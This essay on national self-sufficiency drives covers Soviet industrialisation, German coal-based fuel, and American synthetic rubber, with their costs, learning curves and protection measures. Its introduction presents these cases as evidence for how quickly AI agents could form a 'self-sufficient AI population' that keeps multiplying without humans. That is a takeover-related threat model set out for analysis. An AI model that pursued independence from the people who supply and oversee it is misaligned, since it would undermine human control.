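# What national self-sufficiency drives show about the cost and speed of escaping dependence on suppliers, and how AI agents would differ

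## What it takes to replace a foreign supplier

Import substitution means replacing imported goods with domestic production, usually with the help of tariffs, quotas or subsidies. Its extreme form is autarky, in which a country does without foreign trade or aims to. Governments have tried import substitution to prepare for war, get round an embargo, save scarce foreign currency, or build industries that richer countries already had. The Soviet Union pursued it in machinery from 1928, Germany in fuel during the 1930s, and much of Latin America in consumer goods after the Depression. China is pursuing it in computer chips today.

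The word "self-sufficiency" covers several aims, some much harder than others. A country that wants to make a final product at home, such as cloth or cars, can often do so within a few years by importing the looms, presses and components and doing only the last stages itself. Making the looms and presses is much harder, because capital goods (machines and equipment used to make other goods) come in many specialised types, each with few buyers, and making them takes skills that running them does not teach. Even a country that makes both the product and the machines may make them at several times the foreign price, or a decade behind the technology frontier, which is the best performance and cost available anywhere at a given date. Confusing these aims has been expensive. *The Rise and Fall of Import Substitution* (Irwin, 2021) recounts that when economists began to measure results in the 1960s,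 they repeatedly found that factories meant to save foreign currency spent much of it on components and capital goods.

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, depend on people to make their chips, supply their electricity and repair the buildings that house them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI population" for AI systems and machinery that could keep multiplying if every human died. How far off such a population is depends partly on how hard it is to replace a whole chain of suppliers, and national drives for self-sufficiency are the closest record we have of attempts to do that.

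### The idea and its critics

The modern case for import substitution grew out of the Great Depression. World trade collapsed in the early 1930s, and countries that relied on exporting raw materials could buy far fewer manufactured goods with what they sold. *Changing the Trade and Development Consensus* (Irwin, 2024) describes how this turned the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch from a free trader into a protectionist. Prebisch later became the leading figure at the United Nations' Economic Commission for Latin America. He and the economist Hans Singer gave their names to the hypothesis that raw materials lose value relative to manufactured goods over the long run. Many development economists of the 1950s also believed that foreign demand for raw materials grew slowly and responded little to price. On this view, a poor country could not earn many more dollars by exporting more, so it had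 to be careful how it spent the dollars it had.

Prebisch's remedy was narrower than its later reputation suggests. He wanted to change the composition of imports by restricting consumer goods, especially luxuries, and letting capital goods in freely, and the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal agreed. Under this plan, a country would still depend on foreigners for machines and would buy more of them. Prebisch did not want autarky, which he called "an error of incalculable dimensions" even for a Latin American trade bloc.

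Ragnar Nurkse, another of the early development economists, doubted that trade policy could replace foreign suppliers at all. He argued that every imported machine is an investment, and somebody has to save to pay for it. A tariff creates a protected market but no savings, and a large plant is unprofitable where the market is small. Banning imported luxuries could even make matters worse by drawing scarce capital into producing them at home. By the end of the decade, Nurkse added that countries had largely finished replacing imported consumer goods, which left little scope for a strategy based on that alone.

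By 1964 Prebisch himself was complaining that high tariffs around small national markets had encouraged small, uneconomical plants. Field evidence weakened the case for protection more. The Oxford economist Ian Little, who had supported India's planning, visited a state factory for electrical machinery at Bhopal in 1965 for the World Bank and concluded that the government's own figures from 1957 should have been enough to reject it. Three books published in 1970 and 1971, by Little and others, documented the costs of protection in several countries. The remaining defenders replied that governments had carried out a sound idea badly. They were partly right, since few governments had chosen their industries by any rule. The Indian official V. K. Ramaswami told the economist Jagdish Bhagwati that he allocated foreign currency among industries without any meaningful criteria. Such evidence is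 stronger against indiscriminate protection than against protecting a few carefully chosen industries.

### When protection repays its cost

The infant industry argument, which Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List made some two centuries ago, is older than Prebisch's and concerns experience rather than foreign currency. A new industry's costs would fall as it gained experience, but established foreign firms undersell it before it can gain any. The government should therefore protect it for a time so that it can gain experience and, the argument goes, become competitive. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) models this with a unit cost that falls with cumulative output until it reaches a floor. If the starting cost is so high that nobody buys the domestic product under free trade, the industry never begins, however low the floor.

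That alone does not justify protection. John Stuart Mill required that the protection be temporary and that the industry later survive without it. Charles Francis Bastable added that the later gains must exceed the cumulative cost of the protection. Economists call these two conditions the Mill–Bastable test. A made-up example shows how much stricter Bastable's condition is. Suppose a good costs 100 to import, and domestic factories make 1,000 units a year at a loss of 25 each for five years, after which their cost settles at 90. The industry can then survive without protection, as Mill required. The early losses total 125,000, and the country saves 10,000 a year afterward. Without interest, the savings cover the losses in twelve and a half years. At 5% interest they take about twenty-four years, and at 8% they never do. If the cost had settled at 100, the same as imports, the industry would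 have met Mill's condition without recovering any of the losses.

The infant industry argument also depends on know-how leaking from the firm that paid for it to other domestic firms. A firm that keeps all the benefit of its own learning has every reason to bear the early losses itself, so subsidies are redundant if nothing else is wrong with the market. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) make this point about chips in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. Melitz assumes that know-how leaks completely within a country and not at all across the border. But Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found that memory chip firms between 1974 and 1992 learned three times as much from a unit of their own output as from a unit of another firm's, whether the other firm was domestic or foreign. A government that subsidises learning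 under those conditions pays partly for its foreign competitors' progress, though its own firms also pick up some of what foreign firms have learned.

Economists also disagree about which form of protection to use. Melitz finds that an import quota usually does better than a tariff because its protection shrinks automatically as domestic costs fall, whereas the government has to lower a tariff itself. But he assumes a planner who wants only to maximise welfare. Myrdal, who had real administrations in mind, objected to quotas because an import licence gives its holder an unearned profit and so invites bribery.

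In the example, the Mill–Bastable test counts only money. A government that expects a blockade may knowingly adopt a policy that fails the test and treat the loss as an insurance premium. Goldberg and colleagues accept a version of this reasoning for chips, where production is concentrated in a few firms and countries and a disruption would stop much else. There are still standard ways to measure how large the premium is.

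### Measuring the price of protection

A 50% tariff usually gives a domestic producer much more than a 50% advantage, because the tariff applies to the whole price of the good while the producer contributes only part of its value. Suppose a good sells for 100 abroad and contains 60 of imported inputs. At world prices, a domestic maker has 40 left to pay for labour and capital, and this remainder is its value added. A 50% tariff on the good alone lets the maker charge 150. The inputs still cost 60, so value added rises from 40 to 90. This 125% increase is the effective rate of protection, the percentage by which trade barriers raise an industry's value added above its level at world prices.

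| | World prices | 50% tariff on the good only | 50% on the good, 20% on inputs | 50% on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the good | 100 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Cost of imported inputs | 60 | 60 | 72 | 90 |
| Value added | 40 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
| Effective rate of protection | – | 125% | 95% | 50% |

Greenaway and Milner (2003), in *Effective Protection, Policy Appraisal and Trade Policy Reform*, set out the general formula, which owes its systematic form to the economist Max Corden:

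effective rate = (tariff on the good − input share × tariff on inputs) ÷ (1 − input share)

The input share is the share of inputs in the good's price under free trade, here 0.6. The effective rate rises as the domestic share of the good's value falls. *The Foreign Exchange Regime and Resource Allocation* (Frank, Kim and Westphal, 1975) gives the example of a car plant that adds only 10% of the car's value. With duty-free parts and a 100% tariff on finished cars, its effective rate is 1,000%. These tariffs heavily reward final assembly but give firms no reason to make the parts.

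Protecting the parts as well creates a different problem, because a tariff on inputs is a tax on whoever uses them. Exporters are hurt most. One that sells abroad at 100 and pays 72 for inputs instead of 60 keeps 28 instead of 40, an effective rate of protection of minus 30%. Yet exports earn the foreign currency needed to buy machines. A country that moves from final goods back towards materials and capital goods faces this conflict at every step. The American tariffs of 2025 are a recent example. Blanchard, Boice and Johnson (2025), in *Effective Protection with Global Value Chains*, estimate that these tariffs raised protection more for suppliers of inputs, such as metals, than for industries further down the chain, such as machinery and shipbuilding. They present the results as thought exercises and use a rebuilt measure of protection, because they consider the theory behind the classic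 one decades out of date.

The older formula assumes that manufacturers use inputs in fixed proportions, so it overstates protection when they can switch between inputs. It also cannot predict which industries will grow. But Greenaway and Milner defend it as a robust guide to which industries enjoy more protection than others, which is enough for comparing industries or periods.

For the country, the equivalent measure for the same factory is domestic resource cost, the value of domestic resources used to save one unit of foreign exchange. In the example, the country no longer pays 100 for the finished good but still pays 60 for its inputs, so it saves 40 on each good. If the factory spends its whole 90 on labour and capital that could have been useful elsewhere, the country is spending 90 to save 40, a domestic resource cost of 2.25. Anything above 1 is a loss when both sums are valued at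 a realistic exchange rate. Martínez Ruiz (2003), in *Autarkic Policy and Efficiency in the Spanish Industrial Sector*, used this measure to rank Spanish industries in 1958, after two decades of Franco's drive for autarky.

The two measures can diverge because, as Frank and colleagues stress, a high effective rate may mean that a factory is wasteful or merely that its owners are making excess profits. If 30 of the 90 is monopoly profit, the resources used up are worth 60 and the domestic resource cost falls to 1.5. Buyers are no better off, but part of what they pay goes to the owners instead of being wasted. The worst case is negative value added, where the inputs alone would cost more on the world market than the finished good. Irwin cites a 1965 calculation that many Pakistani industries were in this position.

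### Practice, know-how and a moving target

Whether a high cost is temporary depends on the learning curve, which is how much unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. Irwin and Klenow estimated an average fall of 20% per doubling across seven generations of memory chips, and Goldberg and colleagues estimated about 22% for chips made to order between 2004 and 2019. Much of the fall comes from higher yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Early in a chip's production, as much as 90% of output may be defective. With experience that share can drop below 10%, so the same spending produces about nine times as many saleable chips.

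If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, a cost of 100 falls to 80, then 64, then 51. Halving the cost therefore takes slightly more than three doublings, which means cumulative output must reach about 8.6 times its starting level. A latecomer with a small market takes a long time to make that many units, so it learns slowly. A producer that has made 10,000 units and sells 100,000 a year will halve its cost in about nine months. One that sells 10,000 a year from the same start needs more than seven and a half years. Because cost falls with the number of units made, a latecomer needs customers as well as time, and a government can more easily extend protection than find customers.

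Studies disagree about how much experience with old products helps with new ones. Irwin and Klenow found little carry-over between generations of memory chips, which would let a newcomer enter at the next generation without much handicap. Goldberg and colleagues found that experience with one technology does lower a producer's costs in others, so an early lead compounds. The two studies cover different products and use different data. Irwin and Klenow could follow individual firms, while Goldberg and colleagues knew only the country where each chip was made and had to treat each country as one producer.

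Producers learn from one another as well as through repetition. Some of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which people have from practice but haven't fully written down, such as an operator's sense of why a process has drifted. Irwin and Klenow quote the economist John Tilton, who wrote in 1971 that much of what a chip firm learns either applies only to one operation or moves to another plant "only with technical assistance from the firm having the know-how". Even within IBM, engineers at the Sindelfingen and Burlington plants met periodically to compare, step by step, why their yields differed. A foreign competitor that has the drawings and machines but can't attend such meetings has to rediscover the rest. Goldberg and colleagues found no domestic chip industry outside the United States that grew up without substantial foreign technology, whether through foreign investment, joint research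 or licences. The quickest way to replace a supplier has been to learn from an existing one, which can refuse to help.

Foreign suppliers keep improving while a new producer tries to catch up. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, the price of memory chips of constant performance fell by a factor of 27,270 between 1974 and 1996, or by half about every eighteen months. To match that pace through practice alone, a producer whose costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output would have to multiply that output more than eightfold every eighteen months. No firm confined to a steady home market can do that for long, so it must also keep acquiring new designs and machines. Keeping up is much easier for a product like petrol, which changes little from decade to decade.

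### Five yardsticks

Programmes as different as a Soviet tractor works and a Chinese chip factory can be compared on capital, time, skills and price penalty. Capital is the money spent on plant and equipment, together with the consumption that people gave up to pay for it. Time can be measured until first output, until the product can hold its market without protection, or until it reaches the technological frontier. These dates may be decades apart, and some programmes never get past the first. Skills covers who knew how to do the work and where they had learned it, including any foreign engineers and licences. The price penalty is how much more the product costs to make at home than to import, and the effective rate of protection and domestic resource cost measure it more precisely.

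Remaining dependence is the hardest to measure. The value of remaining imports is a poor guide, since a part worth 1% of a machine can halt the whole production line if it is a chokepoint, an input with one or very few suppliers and no ready substitute. Governments prefer to publish a self-sufficiency rate, the share of a country's demand met by domestic supply, but it depends on which firms and products they count. If domestic factories supply every unit of the good in the example above, the rate is 100%. Measured by value at world prices, it is 40%, because imports still make up 60 of every 100 in value. Neither figure includes the machines in the factory.

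## The Soviet Union, 1928 to 1945: buying foreign factories in order to stop importing

The Soviet government began import substitution with machinery, whereas most governments that have tried it started with consumer goods and left machinery for later. The first five-year plan, from 1928 to 1932, put the country's investment into steel, electricity, tractors and machine tools. Soviet industry could not yet equip such plants, so the government bought them abroad, intending to make their products at home and eventually the equipment too. Its monopoly of foreign trade let it decide how to spend all the country's export earnings.

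### Grain out, machines in

The Soviet Union had few manufactured goods that foreigners wanted. Such goods made up only 2% of its sales to Britain, according to Yanson's *Foreign trade in the USSR*, a Soviet account from the 1930s. The rest was food and raw materials, mainly timber, oil products, wheat, furs and flax. To export more, the state took grain from the peasants, increasingly by force, and sold about 5 million tonnes a year abroad in 1930 and 1931.

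The proceeds went first to buying machinery. In *Russia's Economic Growth*, Rozengol'ts (1934), the commissar for foreign trade, announced that the country no longer depended on capitalist suppliers and gave customs figures for three of these years. The figures are in gold rubles, each worth about 51 US cents at the official rate.

| Imports, million rubles | 1929 | 1931 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
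| Machines and accessories | 207 | 490 | 131 |
| Farm machines and spare parts | 28 | 26 | 2.5 |
| Tractors and spare parts | 35 | 80 | 2.4 |
| Sum of the three | 270 | 596 | 136 |
| Cotton, wool and leather | 241 | 86 | 35 |

Machinery imports more than doubled between 1929 and 1931, then fell by over three-quarters by 1933. Spending on foreign cotton, wool and leather fell by almost two-thirds while machinery imports were still rising. Lower world prices explain part of that drop, but the government was also plainly cutting back on materials for clothes and shoes to equip factories. Rozengol'ts told his audience that equipment imports in 1933 were roughly 60 million rubles, less than half the sum in his own table. The customs figure is safer to use, because he was presenting the fall as a triumph.

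The Depression made the Soviet Union an unusually powerful customer. By Rozengol'ts's count, it bought 17% of the machinery exports of nine leading countries in 1928–29 and 45 to 50% in 1932. According to British customs figures that Yanson reproduces, 82% of Britain's machine tool exports went there in 1931. Engineering firms that had lost their other customers had a strong reason to sell to the Soviet Union and to teach it what they knew.

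Domestic production grew alongside imports, but from a low base. An April 1932 census counted 159,000 lathes that workshops had installed since the Revolution, about 100,000 of them foreign. The domestic share had risen from 22% before the First World War to 38% during the five-year plan. In 1934, Rozengol'ts claimed, "There is not a machine we cannot manufacture."

### Paying to be taught

Soviet engineers had first tried to manage without the foreign supplier's help. In the 1920s the Putilovets works in Leningrad copied the Fordson, an American tractor made by Ford. Melnikova-Raich (2010) recounts that the managers claimed to be making two a day, but Ford's Charles Sorensen found they were making about twenty a month. The engineers did not know what materials the parts required, and Sorensen remarked that "you can't find that out merely by pulling the machine apart".

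The government then turned to buying complete factories and hiring people to start them up. It hired Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect who had designed Ford's River Rouge works, for a tractor plant at Stalingrad. His firm prefabricated the plant in Detroit and shipped it in 1929, and American engineers supervised its assembly (Buck-Morss 2015). JTA's *Soviet Commissions Detroit Jewish Architect to Design $4,000,000 Tractor Factories* put the buildings at about $4 million and their capacity at 40,000 tractors a year. Time's *Art* column called it a $30 million plant. Rozengol'ts counted 35 million rubles of imports for it, or about $18 million, so the buildings were a small part of the cost. The plant produced its first tractors in 1930.

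In early 1930 Kahn's firm became consulting architect for all Soviet industrial construction. The University of Michigan's *Built in the U.S.S.R. by Detroit* explains that the firm's modular designs suited a country trying to build quickly, because they used cheap components that builders could swap to fit local conditions. Kahn's chief engineer in Moscow wrote that the firm's task was to "control, teach and design", and that by the end of the second year it controlled 3,000 designers in Moscow and seven branch offices. When the firm left in 1932, the Soviet Union had a large staff who had learned factory design on the job.

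American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*, written in the 1980s, sets out the terms of Ford's May 1929 contract for cars and trucks. Ford would provide construction plans and equipment for plants that would eventually make 100,000 vehicles a year, and the two sides would exchange several hundred engineers and foremen. The Soviet government promised to buy about $30 million worth of Ford vehicles and parts, though it took less than half the vehicles. Workers at Nizhny Novgorod, soon renamed Gorky, began assembling imported parts in February 1930. Officials then sent the Ford supervisor to the Black Sea for two months to make sure the assembly plants would run without him. The full production plant, which needed 40 million rubles of imports, opened in January 1932, two years and eight months after the contract.

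The Soviet Union moved quickly partly because it accepted a product that Ford was about to abandon. While Gorky was preparing to make the four-cylinder Model A, Ford was changing over to V-8 engines, and the Soviet contract let it sell $3 million of production equipment that it would otherwise have scrapped. The purchase was sensible for a country with hardly any cars and trucks, but it left Soviet carmaking behind the latest technology.

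Getting a plant to work well took longer than building it. Some 380 American engineers and foremen helped run the Stalingrad plant, but it soon became known for poor quality and broken machinery. Many of its workers had never seen an electric light before. An American instructor reported that tractors capable of ten years of hard work lasted three seasons on Soviet farms. Part of the trouble was political. Managers under pressure to meet quotas drove new machines until they broke, and an honest mistake could lead to a charge of sabotage.

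The steelworks at Magnitogorsk in the Urals, which the planners modelled on the mills of Gary, Indiana, was harder still to build. The American firm Arthur G. McKee was the main foreign contractor, while another American firm built the coke plant and a German firm built the rolling mill. By the end of 1932 work was so far behind that the planners postponed completion to 1937, the end of the second five-year plan. John Scott, an American welder who worked there, saw workmates die of cold, hunger and accidents. Thousands of the labourers were political prisoners or dispossessed peasants. But Scott also saw people learn to run the plant. A mill that kept breaking down in 1934 was handling all the steel the furnaces could supply a year later, and by 1936–37 Soviet engineers were taking over from the foreigners. In 1938 he estimated that the wider industrial region was still producing only 45%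 of what the planners had projected.

German firms sold even more of this kind of help than the better-known American firms. Gateway to Russia's *What role did Germany play in industrializing the USSR in the 1930s?* cites the historian Boris Shpotov, who counted 170 technical assistance agreements between 1923 and 1933, 73 of them signed by German companies. The Soviet Union could learn from several countries without depending on any one of them, because they were competing for its orders.

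### Did the Soviet Union stop buying because it could?

According to the official account, machinery imports fell because the new factories had made them unnecessary. The tractor plants are the best evidence for this. The Soviet Union spent more than 225 million rubles on imported tractors, compared with 75 to 80 million on imported equipment for the three factories that replaced them. Tractor imports did nearly cease, though the factories cost more than the equipment figure, which excludes the Soviet steel, labour and building materials used to build them.

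Dohan (1976), in *The Economic Origins of Soviet Autarky 1927/28-1934*, argues that the general collapse of trade after 1931 was nonetheless unforeseen and that its causes were beyond the planners' control. *Depression Stalinism* describes how world grain prices were already falling in the 1920s as farming mechanised and new land came into use. The Depression then lowered the prices of the Soviet Union's other exports. This fall in raw material prices, which also turned Prebisch into a protectionist, meant that the Soviet Union had to export more grain and timber for each machine it imported. Foreign governments also restricted Soviet goods. France and Belgium began to require licences for several of them in October 1930, and the United States imposed temporary embargoes on products from lumber to manganese.

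Collectivisation, the forced merging of peasant farms into collectives, added to the strain. It gave the state control of the harvest, but peasants slaughtered much of their livestock, including plough horses. Planners had expected to import 12,000 tractors in 1929/30, but Soviet farms received 23,000 foreign ones in 1930. The tractors burned fuel that the country could have exported. By 1932 farming used about 52% of Soviet kerosene output, up from very little five years earlier.

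The government covered the gap with short-term credit, whose terms would have been hard to sustain even in good years. British guarantees usually lasted only twelve months and, Yanson complained, cost 8 to 10% a year. The bills of Amtorg, the Soviet trading company in New York, traded at a discount rate of 27% before confidence returned. About 625 million rubles of foreign debt fell due in 1933, more than the country had spent on machinery in the peak year of 1931. In February 1933 the government banned imports of many types of machine that it had planned to buy.

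Soviet officials' writings from the time support Dohan. In 1929 and 1930 many Soviet economists projected that total imports would keep growing even as imports of some items fell. Between 1932 and 1935 most Soviet analysts denied that the new factories were meant to reduce total imports, and pointed to the demand for machinery that industry still could not meet. Soviet writers only later presented the decline in trade as the natural result of a developed industry. Still, Soviet leaders had long wanted independence. Lenin said in 1920 that buying machinery quickly would bring economic independence sooner. It seems most likely that the leadership always meant to replace particular imports, but that debt and falling prices then forced it to give up many others well before it was ready.

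The historian Oscar Sanchez-Sibony goes further, calling the Soviet Union the least autarkic country of the 1930s by volume of trade, because it kept pushing exports while their value fell (interviewed in Khan's *Unexpected Guests?*, 2020). That may be true of exports, but it is hard to reconcile with imports. Tractor imports fell from 80 million rubles to 2.4 million in two years, a drop too large for falling prices to explain.

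The dispute affects how much one should infer from a high self-sufficiency rate. By the later 1930s domestic plants supplied the great bulk of the machinery that Soviet industry installed. Some of that was real progress. Dohan cites an estimate that the real cost of producing machinery fell by about 68% between 1927/28 and 1932. But the domestic share also rises when a country runs out of foreign currency and its factories go without the machinery they would have imported.

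### The cost, and whether there was a cheaper way

People in the countryside suffered most. The state kept collecting grain through poor harvests and was still exporting some in 1932, as famine spread through Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia. Most historians estimate that between five and eight million people died. Neither domestic resource cost nor an effective rate of protection can measure harm of this kind.

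Output did grow quickly. Davies and Harrison estimate that real income per head rose by roughly 60% between 1928 and 1940, while slides by Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2012) give 80% for GDP per head. The slides also show machine tool output rising 20-fold and the share of the labour force in farming falling from 74% to 54%. Economists disagree about how much of this growth Stalin's policies caused.

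Robert Allen's *Farm to Factory* (2003) gives the most favourable serious assessment of Soviet industrialisation. Allen recalculated living standards and found that consumption per head collapsed in the famine years but was roughly a quarter higher in the late 1930s than in 1928. He then simulated the decade under different policies and found that two of them produced most of the growth. The state put a large share of investment into producer goods, which made further investment possible, and it gave factories output targets and easy credit, so they hired workers whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away. Collectivisation added little, since the simulated economy industrialised almost as fast when peasants kept their farms and sold their crops on a market.

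Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013) reach a much harsher verdict in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* In a summary that Anti-Dismal's *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (2014) reprinted, they answer the question with "a definite 'no'". They model an economy with farm and industrial sectors and measure "wedges", the gaps between how labour, capital and goods were allocated and how smoothly working markets would have allocated them. A large gap between farm and factory earnings, for instance, suggests that something is keeping people on the land. They estimate productivity and wedges for tsarist Russia between 1885 and 1913, project them forward as if the Revolution had never happened, and compare the result with Stalin's economy. By this comparison, his policies left people worse off by the equivalent of 24% of their consumption in 1928–40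 and better off by 16% after 1941. Someone born in 1928 would have lost about 1% over a lifetime, before counting political repression. These figures measure welfare against an imagined alternative, so they do not mean that consumption itself fell by 24%.

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise. Allen thinks tsarist growth had depended on high grain prices and railway building and was running out, so a capitalist Russia would probably have stayed poor. Cheremukhin and colleagues assume it would have continued on its earlier path. Neither side can prove its view, though the fall in grain prices during the 1920s supports Allen's doubts. They are closer on collectivisation, since nothing in either study suggests that industry needed it.

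Both studies also estimate the cost of the whole programme of forced industrialisation, without separating out the cost of replacing foreign suppliers. Even if the Soviet Union had left the peasants alone, it would still have needed foreign machines and a way to pay for them. A model based on consumption also captures little of the programme's value for defence. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the 2013 paper, calls the Magnitogorsk complex "a priceless asset for the world come World War II". This in effect treats part of the cost as insurance against war.

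### What the country still imported in wartime

Germany invaded in June 1941 and within months held much of the Soviet Union's industrial west. Some of the 1930s tractor plants that Kahn's firm had designed were already making tanks, as Melnikova-Raich (2011) notes, and Soviet industry went on to build most of the Red Army's weapons.

The Soviet Union could not supply everything else as well. It received about $11 billion of goods under Lend-Lease, the US programme that supplied allies without immediate payment. These included some 400,000 trucks and jeeps, nearly 2,000 locomotives, aviation fuel, aluminium, copper, explosives, telephone cable, machine tools and a great deal of food. The country was now importing both machines and grain, which it had earlier exported to pay for machines.

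Soviet industry could make some of the items on that list. It had built trucks and locomotives before the war, and could switch those factories to tanks and shells because American trucks and locomotives were arriving. Other shortages, including much of the food and part of the aluminium, came from losses to the German advance. The Dnieper dam had powered a large aluminium works that the Soviet Union had to evacuate in 1941. High-octane aviation fuel is better evidence of lasting dependence. The country had plenty of crude oil, but its refineries could not make enough of the fuel that modern aircraft engines needed, so the United States sent refinery equipment as well as fuel. It also sent a complete tyre factory from Ford's River Rouge works.

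## Synthetic fuel and rubber in Germany, the United States and South Africa

Germany had the reverse of the Soviet fuel problem. Its chemists could make good petrol, but the country had almost no petroleum. Germany, the United States and South Africa each tried to replace an imported raw material with a synthetic one that chemists already knew how to make, so their programmes come close to showing how quickly a state can build an industry when the technology already exists, and how much it costs.

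### Two ways to make petrol from coal

Germany's lack of oil mattered little while coal heated its homes and powered its factories and navy. According to *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984), that began to change in the first decade of the twentieth century, as cars, lorries and aeroplanes that needed petrol and ships that burned oil came into use. Coal has less than one hydrogen atom for each carbon atom, while petrol has about two, so making petrol from coal mainly requires raising the share of hydrogen. German chemists found two ways to do this.

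Friedrich Bergius developed coal hydrogenation between 1910 and 1925. A hydrogenation plant grinds coal, mixes it with heavy oil into a paste, and heats the paste with hydrogen to about 450°C at a pressure at least 200 times that of normal air. The heat breaks up the large molecules in the coal and hydrogen attaches to the broken ends, producing a heavy oil. In a second stage, the plant vaporises this oil and passes it over a catalyst with more hydrogen to make petrol. In *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*, Stranges credits much of the success to Matthias Pier of the chemical company IG Farben, who introduced the two stages and catalysts that could withstand sulphur in the late 1920s.

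Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch invented the other process in 1923. It takes the coal apart completely and builds new molecules from the pieces. Steam reacts with hot coke to give carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The plant removes the sulphur, then passes the gas over a cobalt catalyst at about 200°C, where the carbon atoms join into chains:

n CO + (2n + 1) H₂ → CₙH₂ₙ₊₂ + n H₂O

Chains of about eight carbon atoms are the right length for petrol, and those of more than twenty form wax. The Fischer–Tropsch catalyst produces a range of lengths, which the plant then separates. The chains are mostly straight, so they burn well in diesel engines but make poor petrol. Hydrogenation yielded good aviation and motor petrol, so Germany expanded it much further than Fischer–Tropsch. A German expert interviewed after the war by BIOS, a British intelligence body, thought Fischer–Tropsch belonged to the chemical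 industry. Manufacturers were turning some 80,000 tons of its diesel oil into soap each year.

### Germany's Four Year Plan

IG Farben began making petrol from coal at Leuna in 1927, shortly before the price of oil collapsed. In April 1930 the government raised the duty on imported oil from 77 to 129 marks a tonne, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis, Vol. 163*. The duty alone was not enough, because synthetic petrol cost several times as much as imported petrol before tax. In December 1933 the new Nazi government guaranteed IG Farben, for ten years, a price that covered its costs and a 5% return on capital. The next year the government forced lignite producers to form a company that would build more plants.

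In 1936 Hitler demanded that the economy be ready for war within four years and put Hermann Göring in charge of a Four Year Plan. Georg Thomas, the general who ran the armed forces' economic staff, called it "military economy at its purest", according to Nuremberg trial records that the Mazal Library reproduces. ETHW's *Synthetic Fuels* describes a goal of tripling total fuel output, natural and synthetic, with state support that was more legislative than financial. Motorists and other buyers thus paid for much of the programme through higher prices.

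By 1945 German companies had built twelve hydrogenation plants and nine Fischer–Tropsch plants. Between 1939 and 1945 hydrogenation produced 18 million tonnes of fuel and Fischer–Tropsch another 3 million, according to *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*. American oil wells produced as much in under two months. Newswise reports that both processes used much more energy than the fuel contained, but that by 1943 the plants supplied half of Germany's oil, including most of its aviation fuel. Most of the rest came from Romania and from wells in Germany and Austria. German crude output rose from 3.8 million barrels in 1938 to almost 12 million in 1944, mainly because Germany had annexed Austria and its oilfields, according to Luftwaffe Lovers (2016), an air-war history blog.

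The plants kept the German armed forces moving through more than four years of war, but they were also good targets. American bombers began attacking them systematically in May 1944. American investigators later found that output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month before the raids to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. The plants' output of aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September. Germany had protected itself against a naval blockade by concentrating its fuel supply in about twenty large plants, which long-range bombers could find and hit repeatedly. Some also supplied gases for synthetic rubber and nitrogen for explosives, so one raid could interrupt several industries.

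German chemists had made rubber from coal too. Their general-purpose rubber, Buna S, consists of long elastic chains of two chemicals, butadiene and styrene. According to American figures reproduced in *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), natural rubber fell from 97,000 of the 131,000 tons Germany used in 1938 to 4,000 of 144,000 in 1943. Buna supplied 90,000 tons that year, and reclaimed rubber the rest. IG Farben used concentration camp prisoners to build another Buna works beside Auschwitz. Many thousands of them died, and the works never produced any rubber.

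### The American rubber programme

In early 1942 Japan overran the plantations of Southeast Asia and cut off 97% of America's natural rubber supply, according to Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*. Within three years the United States was making more synthetic rubber than all the rubber it had used in 1941.

| Year | Synthetic rubber produced, long tons | All rubber consumed, long tons |
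|---|---|---|
| 1941 | a few thousand | 781,000 |
| 1942 | 3,000 by mid-year (Buna S only) | 394,000 |
| 1943 | 217,000 | 489,000 |
| 1944 | about 700,000 (Buna S only) | 711,000 |
| 1945 | about 820,000 | – |

A long ton is slightly more than a tonne. The figures for 1942 and 1945 come from ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008), the 1943 figure from Solo, and the consumption figures from Field. The 1944 production figure is an estimate based on Solo's count of the butadiene available that year.

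American companies had begun learning about synthetic rubber long before the war. In 1927 and 1929 Standard Oil of New Jersey signed agreements with IG Farben to share research. Standard mainly wanted the German methods of making petrol, but it also gained a share in Buna, the German synthetic rubber. In 1938 and 1939 German experts brought American tyre companies test results, mixing techniques and finished tyres. When war broke out in September 1939, IG Farben assigned the jointly held patents to Standard for the United States and the British and French empires. Germany had taught the technology to a future enemy for commercial reasons, much as Ford and German engineering firms had taught the Soviet Union.

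Standard raised the idea of a synthetic rubber industry with American military officials in January 1939. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor almost three years later, no one had started building a plant to make butadiene, the scarcest ingredient. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* (Field, 2023) traces much of the delay to Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's main lending agency. Jones turned down a 100,000-ton programme in November 1940 and cancelled the effort the following February, saying the country had enough natural rubber for three years. After protests, he offered to pay for four small demonstration plants, but not for butadiene production. In May 1941 the head of war production told him to proceed with 40,000 tons.

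After Pearl Harbor the target rose to 400,000 tons in January 1942, about 700,000 in March and 845,000 tons of Buna S alone in September. Officials, oil companies and farm-state senators fought over what to make butadiene from. Standard's plan used only petroleum. The senators wanted to use grain alcohol, which distilleries could supply quickly and which would give farmers a market for their grain. Jones later told investigators, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it." In May 1942, under pressure from Congress, officials assigned 220,000 tons of the programme to alcohol.

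That decision saved the programme. Union Carbide's alcohol-based works at Institute, West Virginia, shipped its first Buna S on 31 March 1943, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *March 31, 1943*. Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* reports that the site had been a swamp a year earlier. Alcohol supplied about four-fifths of the butadiene the country made in 1943 and about two-thirds in 1944. The three largest petroleum-based plants opened only in 1944 and ran below their rated capacity.

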